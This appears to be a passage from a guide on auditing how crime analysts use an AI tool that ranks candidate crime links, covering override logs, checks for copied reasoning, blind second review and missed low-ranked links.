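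The time an analyst spends on each candidate's file is most useful for finding links that were reported without opening the file at all. Other times are harder to interpret. Two minutes could mean that the analyst barely read the file, or that they saw at once that the suspect was in prison on the day of the crime. A long time doesn't show careful reading if the file was open in the background.

**Overrides.** The ICO expects organisations to log when a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. On a ranked list, an override could mean rejecting the top row or reporting a link to a crime much lower down. An analyst who never disagrees with the tool has no entries in this log, so the unit also needs analysts' reasons for agreeing. A target for overrides would be a mistake, because analysts could meet it by rejecting good suggestions.

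Software can search analysts' written reasons for copied wording, such as phrases from the screen ("MO similarity") or the same sentence in many reports. An auditor can then check whether the reasons include any fact that wasn't on the screen. Some repetition is harmless because analysts share standard terms. An analyst who hasn't checked a link can also easily hide this by rewording the text or having a language model do it.

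In a **blind second review**, a second analyst gets the index offence and a few candidates in random order, including some that the first analyst reported and some they rejected. The second analyst reads the files without seeing the scores, the ranks or the first analyst's conclusions. If they often reject the top-ranked candidate when the first analyst reported it, the ranking may have influenced the first analyst. But a disagreement doesn't show who was right, and two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

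Reviewing candidates from the list also can't reveal true links that were ranked too low to be reviewed. Adding a random sample from further down would hardly help. If one of 37,000 crimes is the true link, a sample of 100 files has about a 0.3% chance of containing it. The second analyst would have to search the database by hand, without seeing the list, and compare the results afterwards. This doubles the searching, so a unit could probably do it for only a few cases a month, and it should choose them at random before anyone has seen the ranking.
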